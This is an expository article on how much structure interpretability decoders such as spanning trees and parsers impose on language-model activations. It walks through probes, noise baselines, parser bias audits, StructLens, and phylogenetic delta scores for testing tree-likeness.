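# How much structure interpretability decoders impose on the representations they read

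## From activations to trees, clusters and graphs

Activations are the intermediate numbers a neural network computes as it turns an input into an output. A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. Each layer then changes these lists, and the model predicts the next token from the last layer's lists. In a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, every layer adds its own contribution to a running total for each token, as Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field. The list at layer twenty is the starting list plus everything the first twenty layers added. In BERT-large, an early language model, each list has 1,024 entries. Engineers choose the training procedure but not what any of these numbers stands for.

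Interpretability researchers have reported finding syntax trees, families of related concepts, graphs and plans inside activations. These objects are discrete, so two words in a syntax tree, for example, are either linked or not. An activation is a list of numbers, perhaps 1,024 decimals, and contains no such links, so researchers use a procedure called a decoder to derive them from the numbers. Many decoders can return only one type of object, and a tree-building algorithm will build a tree from any numbers it receives. Part of the output may therefore be imposed structure, meaning a feature that the decoder would return, or favour, even if the activations lacked it.

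### The four steps of an analysis

A typical analysis collects vectors from the model, computes distances or other scores from them, runs a decoder on the scores, and ends in a claim about the model. The sentence "The old dog chased cats" is short enough to follow through every step.

Linguists describe the syntax of a sentence like "The old dog chased cats" with a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. "The" and "old" link to "dog", and "dog" and "cats" link to "chased". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "The" and "cats" are three apart.

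The researcher runs the sentence through the model and copies the activations at one layer, one list of numbers per word. Each list is a vector, so it gives the coordinates of a point in space, and the five-word sentence becomes five points. When the model splits a word into several tokens, researchers usually average the tokens' vectors, as in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026).

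**Compute distances.** One could measure the straight-line distances between the five points, but the vectors hold a great deal besides syntax. Researchers therefore often train a probe, a small model that predicts some property from activations. The best-known probe for trees comes from Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. It takes the vectors hᵢ and hⱼ of two words, multiplies their difference by a matrix B, and squares the length of the result:

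d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Training adjusts B on a large set of hand-parsed sentences until d(i, j) comes as close as possible to the number of links between the two words. The language model itself stays frozen. B can be quite small: Hewitt and Manning found no further gain once it mapped the vectors into more than 64 or 128 dimensions. Afterwards the probe needs no reference tree and works on new sentences. Suppose it gives these figures for the example, with the true number of links in brackets:

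| | old | dog | chased | cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 1.7 (2) | 1.2 (1) | 2.3 (2) | 3.1 (3) |
| **old** | | 0.9 (1) | 2.1 (2) | 2.8 (3) |
| **dog** | | | 1.1 (1) | 1.8 (2) |
| **chased** | | | | 1.3 (1) |

The decoder usually returns the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words without loops at the lowest total distance. Prim's algorithm finds it by growing a tree one word at a time, always adding the outside word closest to any word already inside. Starting from "The", it adds "dog" (distance 1.2), then "old" (0.9) and "chased" (1.1), both linked to "dog", and finally "cats" (1.3), linked to "chased". The standard score, UUAS (undirected unlabelled attachment score), is the share of the reference tree's links that the decoded tree contains. Here the reference is the linguists' tree, and the decoded tree contains all four of its links.

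The decoder would add nothing if the distances were already perfect. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) points out that tree distances determine the tree uniquely, and that ranking them correctly from shortest to longest is enough. But Prim's algorithm does not check whether its input distances reflect a tree, so it would also connect five random points with four links and no loop.

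Hewitt and Manning concluded from results of this kind on thousands of newspaper sentences that BERT and another early model, ELMo, carry entire syntax trees in the geometry of their vectors. In his blog post on the work, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt is more cautious about what any probe can establish. We want to know whether the model has learned syntax, but a probe only tests whether the model encodes syntax in a form that this particular probe can extract.

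Researchers still use the recipe on current models. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) applies it at many depths in the model, with the same kind of probe and the same minimum spanning tree. The recipe also works for much more than syntax. Replacing the spanning tree with a clustering algorithm yields groups of concepts, and keeping every link shorter than a cut-off yields a graph.

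### Where the structure can come from

The link between "old" and "dog" has several possible explanations, and the finished tree is not enough to distinguish them. The model may encode that the adjective modifies the noun. The probe may have learned to link adjectives to nouns from the thousands of hand-annotated examples it was trained on. The two words are also adjacent, so a method that only joined neighbours would have produced the same link. Finally, the decoder had to attach "old" to some word, whether or not the activations encoded a link.

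The order of words in the input text is enough to recover many of the correct links. In the example, joining each word to the next gives a chain that contains three of the four correct links. Across the test sentences of Hewitt and Manning, such a chain recovered 48.9 percent of the links without a language model. A decoder can recover about as many from any vectors that record word position.

The researcher hopes to learn about the model's computation. The best layer of BERT-large reached 82.5 percent, but vectors from a network with a random, untrained layer already reached 59.8, so the model should not get credit for all of that score.

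Hall Maudslay and colleagues kept the activations and the form of the distance function fixed and changed only the probe's training objective, so that B learned to produce good trees directly instead of good distances. This raised the UUAS in English by 11.1 points. A reviewer objected that building the tree constraint into the training makes it impossible to say whether the probe discovered trees by itself. Hall Maudslay and colleagues accepted the point but replied that it also applies to the original method, whose training data are the same trees in the form of distance tables.

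Training a probe this simple can add only a limited amount of syntactic structure by itself. When Hewitt and Manning trained theirs on word vectors that contain no information about the surrounding sentence, it recovered only 26.8 percent of the links, well below the chain. Training can still raise a score by about ten points, though, which is often as large as the difference between two models being compared.

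What the decoder contributes is the form of the answer: every word joined up, no loops, always one link fewer than there are words.

### Three grades of imposition

Decoders impose structure to different degrees, and it helps to ask of each feature of an output whether it is guaranteed, favoured or informed.

A feature of a decoder's output is guaranteed if every possible output has it. Five words allow ten possible links and hence 1,024 different graphs, of which only 125 are trees. A spanning-tree decoder can return only those 125, whatever the activations are, so its output is no evidence that the activations form a tree. Likewise, if a clustering algorithm must return eight groups, getting eight is no evidence that the activations form eight groups.

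A feature is informed if it changes when the activations change. If the distance between "The" and "old" falls from 1.7 to 1.0, the decoder links "The" to "old" instead of to "dog". The tree then becomes the left-to-right chain, and the UUAS drops to three out of four. The choice among the 125 trees therefore depends on the data, but on less of it than the full table contains. For example, raising the distance between "The" and "cats" from 3.1 to 4.0 doesn't change the tree.

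Favoured features lie in between. The decoder tends to produce them whatever the input, though it can produce something else. The clustering algorithm k-means tends to find compact groups of similar size, and some parsers tend to build trees that branch to the right, which happens to suit English. Favoured features cause the most trouble in practice because they are easy to mistake for findings. Anyone who knows the algorithm can spot a guaranteed feature, but with a favoured one the result could have been different.

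An informed feature depends on the activations, but activations carry word order and other properties of the text as well as whatever the model has computed. Even if the decoder is ruled out as the source of a feature, the feature could still come from the text or the probe.

### Present in the activations, or used by the model

Even if the decoded tree really is in the activations, the model may not use it. Each layer adds to a running total, and later layers can leave part of that total unused. Barez and colleagues describe this unused part as leftover information from earlier processing. Neuroscientists encountered the same problem earlier. They can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise what they see. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues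 (2026) take this as a model for AI research and call for separate evidence that a computation uses what it represents.

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe could often read the right answer from a language model's final layer even when the model had answered wrongly. On those trials, the probe was correct 73.9 percent of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

To show that a network uses information in its activations, a researcher has to intervene on them. The standard example is a network that Li and colleagues trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Probes could recover the board position from its activations, which showed that the information was present. The team then altered the activations to encode a different position, and the predicted moves shifted towards those that would be legal on the altered board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep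 Learning Systems* (2026) treats the two results as separate kinds of evidence, and only the intervention bears on whether the network uses the information.

The other common intervention is ablation, which removes part of the activations to see whether behaviour changes. If a probe reads a property along a single direction w, ablation replaces every activation vector h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, which deletes the component along w. A drop in performance is evidence that the model depended on something in that component, provided the deletion did not also damage other information. Unchanged performance does not show that the model makes no use of the property, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

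The clearest statement of this worry is *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. It argues that methods that break down the activations of one layer in isolation are likely to find features of the activations, which summarise how the activations are distributed, and to miss features of the model, which are the units the model uses in its computation.

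Its simplest example is a network that receives two numbers, x and y. In the data, all the pairs lie on a complicated curve, but the network treats x and y as unrelated. A plot of the activations will show the curve, even though the curve has no role in the computation. Similarly, a tree decoded from the distances at one layer may reflect structure in the data that the model doesn't use.

Another example is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Suppose a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. A dictionary with separate entries for "blue" and "square" needs two active entries to represent a blue square, while one with a "blue square" entry needs only one. Training rewards the autoencoder for having few active entries,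 so the combined entries are favoured in the sense above, and the autoencoder will settle on them whatever the later layers do.

The post also describes a layer of ten neurons that together compute x². The next layer reads a single direction in that ten-dimensional space, and nothing in the activations distinguishes that direction from the others. One reader reproduced the example and recovered the right direction by analysing gradients, which measure how later quantities respond to small changes in the activations. This result tends to support the post, since gradients depend on information from outside the layer.

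Several other readers objected more strongly that the examples did not justify the title. They argued that a layer's activations are a sensible place to start because they contain everything the model needs from that point on, and that a candidate feature can be tested afterwards by intervening on it. Another reader argued that "red square" and "red" plus "square" describe the same thing at different levels, and that people can learn from either description. Apollo Research replied that this defence would apply equally well to the raw neurons, which describe the activations perfectly but explain nothing, and that the whole task is to work out which description matches the later computation. It also agreed that the post contains no conclusive argument, which is why the title includes "may".

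The objections weaken the title but not the main point, because each proposed remedy, whether intervention or gradients, uses information beyond the activations of a single layer. An analysis that stops at the decoded tree uses no such information, so it can support at most a claim that the structure is present.

Claims about plans and goals need stronger evidence because a probe may be able to reconstruct a possible future path from traces of the prompt. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, therefore asks for separate evidence that the model constructed the path and that the path influenced its choice. Without that evidence, a safety team could raise an alarm over a plan the model never acts on, or be reassured by a harmless plan that doesn't affect what the model does.

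## What a decoder returns whatever it is given

A decoder is a fixed algorithm, and usually a short one, so a researcher can work out most of what it adds to a result before collecting any activations. Three questions are enough:

- Which outputs can the decoder produce at all?
- Which changes to its input leave the output alone?
- Which outputs does it favour when the input is noise?

Listing a decoder's possible outputs shows which features every output must have, and feeding it noise shows which features it favours. The audit also asks which changes in the input the decoder ignores, because an output can't be evidence about anything the decoder ignores. The same audit works for k-means, or for a program that draws a graph from a model's written reasoning. The minimum spanning tree is the easiest place to start, because nearly all of the audit's questions have exact answers for it.

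### Auditing the minimum spanning tree

For n points, the decoder always returns a tree with n − 1 links. It can return any of the nⁿ⁻² possible trees, about 2.6 × 10²³ for twenty words, and it returns a particular tree whenever that tree's links are shorter than all the others.

The decoder ignores everything about the distances except their order. This is easy to see from Kruskal's algorithm, which finds the same tree as Prim's. It sorts all the possible links from shortest to longest, then works down the list, keeping a link only if its two ends are not yet connected. The distances affect only the sorting, so squaring them, taking their logarithms or replacing them with their ranks leaves the tree unchanged. *Probabilistic Modeling Using Tree Linear Cascades* (2022) states this for maximum spanning trees, under any strictly increasing transformation of the weights.

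The tree doesn't even depend on the whole ranking. A link outside the tree can enter it only if it is shorter than the longest link on the tree path between its two ends. In the example from the previous section, the decoder kept four links, with lengths 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. If the other six distances were all 1.4, the decoder would return the same tree, and the UUAS would still be four out of four. But "The" would then be as far from "old" as from "cats", although in the tree it is two links from "old" and three from "cats".

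The claim that activations "contain a tree" most naturally means that the distances are additive, so that they equal path lengths along some tree with weighted edges. With perfect distances, "The" to "chased" is 2, the sum of the two links between them, each of length 1. Cubing every distance turns that 2 into 8 but leaves the single links at 1. The cubed distances no longer fit any tree, but the spanning tree and its UUAS don't change. A high UUAS is therefore no evidence that the distances are additive, which has to be tested on the distances themselves.

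### The chance score and a harder baseline

Suppose the distances are independent random numbers. Nothing then distinguishes one pair of words from another, so every pair has the same probability of ending up linked. The tree has n − 1 links, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to share them:

P(link) = (n − 1) / (n(n − 1)/2) = 2/n

In a random minimum spanning tree over n words, each of the n − 1 reference links has a 2/n chance of appearing, so the expected UUAS is also 2/n. That is 40 percent for five words and 10 percent for twenty. Gupta (2026) derives this in *Pairwise edge correlations in random minimum spanning trees*, and the same argument covers a tree drawn uniformly from all possible trees. The links are not independent, but this doesn't affect the average.

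The chance score for a whole data set depends on how the researcher combines the sentences. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* adds up the correct links over all sentences and divides by the total number of links. For one sentence of five words and one of 35, that method gives a chance score of 9.3 percent, while averaging the two sentences' separate chance scores gives 22.9 percent. A reported score is hard to judge unless the baseline is calculated the same way.

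Given independent random distances, the decoder has almost no bias towards particular tree shapes. With four points, four of the 16 possible trees are stars, in which one point links to all the others. A uniform draw therefore gives a star 25 percent of the time, and a minimum spanning tree is a star 26.7 percent of the time. The bias is larger with random vectors, because a vector near the centre of the cloud is close to all the others and tends to become a hub. A hub in a decoded tree may therefore mean only that one word has an unusually central vector. Random vectors with the same spread as the real ones are a safer noise check than random distances. The 2/n figure holds for both, provided the noise is generated the same way for every word.

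For sentences, though, 2/n is much too easy to beat. In the previous section, the chain that joins each word to the next recovered 48.9 percent of the links. At that rate, a twenty-word sentence has about nine of its 19 links between adjacent words. The other ten or so are spread over 171 more distant pairs, so an adjacent pair is roughly eight times as likely to be linked. Beating 2/n, which is 10 percent for a sentence of this length, therefore shows only that the vectors are not noise.

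*Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence* (2021) illustrates how hard it is to beat the chain without a trained structural probe like Hewitt and Manning's. The study scores each pair of words by their statistical dependence under a language model, then decodes a tree from the scores. Across models and languages, the trees mostly reach a UUAS of 40 to 50 percent, and the chain does about as well. With multilingual BERT, the decoded trees and the chain both score 48 percent on Czech, but on Chinese the trees score 40 percent and the chain 45. The study also reports adjacent and longer links separately, which is good practice because the chain gets none of the longer ones.

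Its random trees scored 23 percent on Chinese and 25 percent on Czech, more than 2/n would give for sentences of ordinary length. This is probably because the study decodes projective trees, whose links never cross when drawn above the sentence. Ruling out crossings makes short links more common. With four words, 12 of the 16 trees have no crossings, and seven of those 12 link any given adjacent pair, compared with the half that 2/n would give. Restricting the possible outputs can therefore raise the chance score, and the surest way to find that score is to run the actual decoder on noise.

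### A parser that cannot return some trees

*A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing* (Dyer, Melis and Blunsom, 2019) is the best-known audit of a decoder. It examines a parser that researchers used around 2018 and 2019 to look for grammar in LSTMs, an older type of language model that reads one word at a time and updates a memory. Few people would choose this parser today, but it remains the clearest example of a decoder whose bias can be mistaken for a finding.

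The parser builds phrase-structure trees, which group neighbouring words into phrases and split each phrase in two until only single words remain. Its input is one score per word. In an LSTM the score measures how much of its memory the network discards at that word, on the theory that the network discards more when more phrases have just ended. The parser then works from the top down:

1. Take the whole sentence and find the word with the highest score.
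2. If that word is the first or the last, split it off by itself. Otherwise, cut the sentence just before it.
3. Repeat on every part that still has more than one word.

Dyer and colleagues give the example "some trees grow branches leftwards", whose correct tree is ((some trees) ((grow branches) leftwards)). To separate "some trees" from the rest, the parser has to cut just before "grow", so "grow" must have the highest score in the sentence. But "grow" then also has the highest score in the right-hand part, where it is the first word, so the parser must split it off alone. This leaves "branches leftwards" as a phrase, so no set of scores can produce the correct tree.

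At five words this excludes only one of the 14 possible trees. The losses grow quickly with length. The number of reachable trees, aₙ, starts from a₁ = a₂ = 1 and then follows

aₙ = 2aₙ₋₁ + Σ aₖ₋₁aₙ₋ₖ, with k running from 3 to n − 1

The published formula starts the sum at k = 2, so it counts some trees twice and gives three trees for three words, when only two exist. The parser can reach 2,327 of the 4,862 trees for ten words, a little under half, and about a tenth of the trees for twenty words.

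The parser is also biased toward right-branching trees. In a three-word sentence, if the first word scores highest, it splits off and the other two form a phrase. If the second word scores highest, the parser cuts just before it and again groups the last two. The parser groups the first two only if the third word scores highest. Random scores therefore give the right-branching tree two times out of three. Dyer and colleagues show that, in general, random scores make a phrase at the right end of a sentence twice as likely as a phrase of the same length at the left end. This bias helps the parser on English, which branches to the right.

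How much it helps is harder to determine. The usual measure is F1, which combines the share of the parser's phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases it finds. On newspaper sentences of up to ten words, the parser's right-leaning noise trees score 37.5, uniformly drawn trees score 33.7, and trees from a mirror-image, left-leaning parser score 31.6. On sentences of all lengths, the figures are 19.9, 18.3 and 16.8. The contrast is much larger with scores from a real LSTM. The same network yields an F1 of 60.1 against 46.3 on the short sentences and 47.0 against 33.8 on the full set.

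Part of that 14-point difference probably comes from misreading the scores rather than from the parser's lean. The mirrored version cuts after the top-scoring word, but if the network discards memory when a phrase has just ended, the cut belongs before it. The noise runs suggest that the lean adds perhaps two to four points over a neutral decoder, though it may interact with real scores in ways that noise doesn't reveal. Even a few points matter in this literature. With the same parser, an LSTM variant designed to capture phrase structure scored 65.1 on short sentences and 47.7 on the full set, and the ordinary LSTM came within five points on the former and within one on the latter.

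Dyer and colleagues suggest fixing the parser by scoring the gaps between words instead of the words. Once the parser cuts at a gap, that gap lies outside both of the resulting parts, so it can't force the next cut. But they thought it would be hard to find something in an ordinary network that measures gaps.

### Running the language backwards

The analysis by Dyer and colleagues applies to one parser. In *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) proposed a test that works for any parser. Reversing the word order of an entire right-branching language produces a left-branching one with the same vocabulary and a mirror-image grammar. The test is to train one model on the original text and another on the reversed text, extract trees from both, and subtract one score from the other. If the parser has no directional preference,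 the difference should be close to zero.

They applied the test to three published extraction methods. The largest gap came from the method that used a parser they call MART. With BERT, it scored 35.82 on English and 19.52 on reversed English, a difference of 16.30 points. A rule that makes every phrase branch to the right, without using a model, also scores 35.82 on English.

A gap alone doesn't show whether the preference comes from the parsing algorithm, the features (the numbers the method takes from the model, such as attention weights), or the model. Li and colleagues tested each separately by randomising its input and keeping everything after it neutral. To test a parser, they gave it random scores. To test a type of feature, they filled it with random values and used a parser that had already passed its own test. Only the last step, testing the models, needs trained networks.

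| Component under test | English | Reversed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MART parser, random scores | 26.11 | 15.41 | +10.70 |
| DIST parser, random scores | 18.30 | 18.27 | +0.03 |
| ATTNSPAN parser, random scores | 21.37 | 21.45 | −0.08 |
| Attention to earlier words only, random values | 20.44 | 13.17 | +7.27 |
| Attention to all words, random values | 18.33 | 18.38 | −0.05 |
| BERT, neutral features and parser | 24.93 | 25.23 | −0.30 |
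| GPT-2, neutral features and parser | 23.85 | 26.09 | −2.24 |
| LSTM, neutral features and parser | 28.72 | 26.22 | +2.50 |

Most of MART's gap is present before any model is involved. The parser that Dyer and colleagues analysed also fails, with a gap of 3.22 on random scores. Restricting attention to earlier words, as GPT-2 does, adds a separate rightward lean. Li and colleagues suggest that attention spreads over more words as the sentence goes on, so the largest values are near the start and the parser splits the sentence there first. The evidence about the models is weaker, because GPT-2 and the LSTM lean in opposite directions by a little over two points, and retraining GPT-2 from a different random start can shift its score by about 1.5.

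The test detects only preferences that change when the sentence is reversed, so it misses a preference for balanced trees. ATTNSPAN shows practically no gap on the test, yet on random scores it beats random trees by three points, and Li and colleagues suspect that it favours balance. DIST also favours balance, though more mildly. It cuts the sentence at the highest-scoring gap between words. With four words and random scores for the three gaps, it cuts in the middle first a third of the time, which produces the balanced tree. A uniform draw over trees would produce that tree a fifth of the time.

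Later work does not seem to have taken up the reversal test. *Re-evaluating the Need for Multimodal Signals in Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (2022) instead measures branching directly, averaging the ratio of words under the right branch to words under the left at every fork. All its models produced right-branching trees, but correct English trees also branch to the right, so this ratio can't distinguish a good parser from a biased one. Researchers may have neglected the reversal test because the full version requires a second language model trained on reversed text. Li and colleagues could use only a million lines of Wikipedia and a small newspaper corpus, and nobody is likely to retrain a current frontier model on reversed text for this test. The steps with random scores and random features need no language model, and they revealed the largest bias in the study.

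### StructLens, a current case

*StructLens* (Sakajo, Hudi et al., 2026) builds a tree from every layer of a language model without a trained probe or hand-parsed sentences. At each layer, it converts the distance between each pair of tokens' activations into a similarity, 1/(1 + distance), and finds the maximum spanning tree. Links can run only from an earlier token to a later one, to match the order in which the model processes them.

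Because that last rule only lets links run forwards, loops can't arise, and the choice made for one token never constrains the choice for another. So although StructLens uses a general spanning-tree algorithm, the tree it returns simply links each token to its most similar predecessor.

Only (n − 1)! trees are possible, because the second token has one possible parent, the third has two, and so on. For five words, that is 24 of the 125 trees. The linguists' tree for "The old dog chased cats" is not one of them, because "old" can attach only to "The". Given the distances from the previous section, StructLens would return the left-to-right chain. Any formula for converting distance to similarity gives the same tree, as long as similarity falls as distance grows. On noise, StructLens links each token to a random earlier one, and in a prompt of 1,000 tokens only seven or eight of the 999 links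 would join neighbours.

The real trees look nothing like that. In Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, the first eight words of a multiple-choice prompt form an unbroken chain in most layers from 4 to 16. Random choices would produce that chain about once in 40,000 tries at a single layer. The decoder clearly isn't responsible for these chains, but the model's encoding of word position might be. Sakajo and colleagues tested this by shuffling the tokens and concluded that the chains depend on the original order of the text, not on position alone. They report no run with random vectors or an untrained network; the closest is a checkpoint of another model, OLMo2 7B, after 1,000 training steps.

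A StructLens claim doesn't need a real tree if it can be restated without the word "tree" and lose nothing. This is true of the main finding, that layers fall into blocks with similar trees. The similarity measure counts the links that differ between two layers, so the finding means that within a block most tokens keep the same nearest earlier neighbour. In Llama 3.1 8B the last block starts at layer 18, which is also where the model's answer to a multiple-choice question first becomes readable. The finding that chains of adjacent tokens become more common towards the middle layers and then break up again doesn't need a real tree either.

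Layer pruning does not need a tree either. Researchers can use StructLens scores to help choose which layers to delete from a model, then test the choice by measuring the pruned model's accuracy. With four layers removed from Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy was about 64.5 percent using the tree-based scores and 62.6 percent using cosine similarity. On Qwen2.5 7B, the best tree-based score gave 69.0 percent, while a standard similarity measure that involves no tree gave 75.7 percent.

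Other claims do depend on the tree. Sakajo and colleagues write that models construct subtrees from left to right, and that a subtree which disappears and returns many layers later is a sign that distant layers work together. In Llama, one such subtree links the answer letters A to D in layers 1 to 8 and again in layer 29. Without the tree, the finding is that the same tokens are close together again. Showing that the model builds the subtree and reuses it would require changing it in the early layers and checking the effect at layer 29.

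The shape of the tree matters most in a follow-up study, *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (2026). Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues ran StructLens on translations of the same sentences in eight languages and compared the trees by edit distance, the number of insertions and deletions needed to turn one tree into the other, divided by the size of the larger tree. In two multilingual models, the trees for German, Japanese, Chinese and Indonesian were close to those for English, while the trees for Aranese, Guarani and Jinghpaw, which have little training text, were far from them. The researchers conclude that models organise unfamiliar languages differently, and they describe the trees as summaries of the activations, not as grammatical parses.

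Sentence length may explain much of this. Gemma 3 4B, one of the two models, needs about 27 tokens for the average English sentence and 55 for its Jinghpaw translation. Turning a 27-node tree into a 55-node tree takes at least 28 insertions, so the normalised distance is at least 0.51 whatever the trees look like. Using the average lengths in the same way gives these minimum distances from English:

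| Language | Average tokens | Minimum distance from English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 29 | 0.08 |
| Indonesian | 31 | 0.12 |
| Japanese | 32 | 0.17 |
| German | 35 | 0.23 |
| Aranese | 46 | 0.41 |
| Guarani | 51 | 0.47 |
| Jinghpaw | 55 | 0.51 |

The two groups and the study's finding that Aranese is the closest of the three low-resource languages and Jinghpaw the furthest already appear in this table. Dividing by the size of the larger tree doesn't remove the effect. The models may well organise these languages differently, but showing this would require comparing sentences with equal token counts or subtracting the distance between random StructLens trees of the same two sizes.

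## Testing whether the distances resemble a tree

Biologists faced this problem long before interpretability researchers did. Phylogenetics, the study of evolutionary family trees, often starts from a table of distances between species, such as the share of DNA letters at which they differ. The standard algorithm, neighbor joining, builds a tree by repeatedly merging two items, even when the distances are random. *Evolutionary Analyses of Large Data Sets* (Holland, 2001) therefore recommends checking the distances before building a tree. The check uses only the table, so it also works on distances between activations.

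### Four items at a time

Four items can form two pairs in three ways. For A, B, C and D, this gives three sums of distances:

- d(A,B) + d(C,D)
- d(A,C) + d(B,D)
- d(A,D) + d(B,C)

Suppose the four items sit at the tips of a tree, with A and B at one end of an internal edge and C and D at the other. Each sum counts the four outer branches once. The paths from A to B and from C to D don't cross the internal edge, but both paths in each of the other two sums do. Those two sums are therefore equal, and they exceed d(A,B) + d(C,D) by twice the length of the internal edge.

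This is the four-point condition: the two largest sums must be equal. Retzlaff and Stadler (2018), in *Phylogenetics beyond biology*, state the theorem that makes it useful. Distances among any number of items are additive, meaning that they fit some tree exactly, if and only if every set of four items meets the condition. They add that real data almost never do. A yes-or-no test would therefore reject nearly everything, and biologists instead measure how badly each set of four, or quartet, fails. The delta score does this by comparing the gap that should be zero with the full range of the sums:

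δ = (largest − middle) / (largest − smallest)

The score runs from 0, which means an exact fit, to 1. Adding the same amount to all of one item's distances raises all three sums equally and leaves δ unchanged, so an item doesn't score badly just for being far from everything else.

If a true tree gives sums of 10, 10.4 and 10.4, then δ = 0/0.4 = 0. The fit is perfect, but the internal edge is only 0.2 long, so an error that raised one of the larger sums to 10.6 would raise δ to 0.33. Short internal edges also limit how much error a tree-building method can tolerate.

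Suppose four items sit at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, and distances are measured along the sides. Each pair of opposite sides adds up to 2 and the two diagonals add up to 4, so δ = (4 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 1. A spanning tree still returns three of the four sides. Since all four are equally long, the one dropped depends on a tie-breaking rule, such as the order of the rows in the table. The two corners on the dropped side are neighbours in the square but three links apart in the tree. Activations could easily form such a square. For example, if a model represented colour and shape independently and gave them equal weight, the corners would be blue squares, red squares, red circles and blue circles, in that order.

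In the pure-noise case, six equal distances each receive independent noise from a distribution that is symmetric around zero. No distance appears in more than one sum, so the three sums vary independently around the same centre, m. Replacing each sum s with its mirror image, 2m − s, gives three sums that are exactly as likely as the originals. Mirroring swaps the largest and smallest sums and keeps the middle one in the middle, so it turns δ into 1 − δ. A score of 0.3 is therefore as likely as a score of 0.7, and the average must be 0.5.

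Holland's simulation is consistent with this. With 30 items and random distances between 1 and 2, the scores averaged 0.5012 and were spread almost evenly from 0 to 1. Nearly a tenth of random quartets will therefore score below 0.1, so finding a few tree-like quartets is not evidence that the distances as a whole resemble a tree.

The delta score can detect what the spanning tree ignores. In the previous section, setting six of the ten distances in "The old dog chased cats" to 1.4 left the decoded tree unchanged. The delta scores for the two tables are very different:

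| Quartet | Probe's distances | Six distances set to 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The, old, dog, chased | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| The, old, dog, cats | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| The, old, chased, cats | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| The, dog, chased, cats | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| old, dog, chased, cats | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| **Average** | **0.06** | **0.45** |

### Where the score misleads

If all three sums are equal, the formula divides zero by zero. This happens when the four items join at a single centre, a shape phylogeneticists call a star. A star is a tree, so Holland sets the score to 0 by convention. Potts and Schliep's code in *R/delta.score.R*, part of a widely used phylogenetics package, does the same, but only if the largest and smallest sums are exactly equal. Even the slightest noise raises the average from 0 to 0.5. Unrelated high-dimensional vectors tend to be nearly the same distance apart, so they will score about 0.5 even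 though a star fits them almost perfectly.

Gray, Bryant and Greenhill (2010), in *On the shape and fabric of human history*, prefer a measure without this problem. Their Q-residual is (largest − middle)², calculated after rescaling the distances to average 1, so a near-star scores close to zero. The two measures can disagree, so it makes sense to report both. On vocabulary from 12 Indo-European languages, the average δ was 0.23 and the average Q-residual was 0.03. On Polynesian languages, the averages were 0.41 and 0.02, which makes the Polynesian data less tree-like by δ but slightly more tree-like by the Q-residual.

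The result also depends on which distance is tested. Retzlaff and Stadler prove that a transformation keeps all tree distances additive only if it multiplies them by a constant, adds a constant, or both. Taking the square root of the perfect distances in the example sentence raises the average δ from 0 to 0.25. Hewitt and Manning's probe fits squared lengths to the tree, so the squared lengths are the ones to test.

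A low score doesn't identify which tree the distances fit. Points along a straight line have additive distances, because a chain is a tree. Vectors that encoded only word position could therefore score a perfect 0, so the test can't distinguish syntax from word order.

### Delta plots

Holland, Huber and colleagues (2002), in *δ Plots*, proposed calculating the score for every quartet and drawing a histogram. Tree-like data pile up near zero, while noise gives a nearly flat plot. Holland's thesis, which developed the method, reports these averages:

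| Data | Average δ |
|---|---|
| Random distances, 30 items | 0.50 |
| DNA simulated along a tree, 30 items | 0.21 |
| Mitochondrial DNA, 30 mammals | 0.16 |
| AIDS virus, 21 samples | 0.30 |
| The yeast *Candida albicans*, 266 samples | 0.41 |

Holland expected this order. Viruses can recombine, so different parts of one virus may have different ancestors, and the yeast distances came from a cruder method than sequencing. But even data simulated along a tree scored 0.21, because distances estimated from DNA sequences of 1,000 letters are noisy.

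No single cut-off separates tree data from other data, because the score also depends on the tree's shape. Holland simulated sequences on two trees with 16 tips, one as balanced as possible and the other with its tips branching off one by one. The unbalanced tree scored about three and a half times as high. Gray and colleagues tried several ways to assign the score a significance level and found none reliable. A researcher can still compare a score with those of noise and similar data. Published scores for languages vary widely. Besides the two sets above, *A Bayesian phylogenetic study of the Dravidian language family* reports 0.30 and *Lexical phylogenetics of the Tupí-Guaraní family* reports 0.39.

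Averaging the scores of all the quartets that contain an item shows which items fit worst. In the mammal data, the guinea pig stood out. Removing it lowered the overall average from 0.161 to 0.147, and Holland suspected an error in reading or aligning its sequence. Among the 12 Indo-European languages, Sranan scored highest, at 0.29. Sranan is a creole from Surinam with words from both English and Dutch, so it has no single correct place in a tree.

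### Drawing the conflict

A high score indicates that a tree fits the distances badly, but not what would fit better. *Split Decomposition* (Bandelt and Dress, 1992) presents a method for drawing the conflicts that keep distances from fitting a tree. The method uses splits, which are divisions of the items into two groups. Cutting any branch of a tree produces a split, and all the splits in one tree are compatible with one another. Real distances often support incompatible splits, which cannot all belong to the same tree.

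Bandelt and Dress's method takes two items from each side of a proposed split and compares the three sums of distances given by the three ways of pairing them. On an exact tree, the sum of the two distances within the groups would have to be the smallest. Bandelt and Dress require only that it is never the largest, whichever items one picks. They weight the split by half the smallest gap between this sum and the largest sum, across all choices of items. On an exact tree, the weight equals the length of the corresponding branch.

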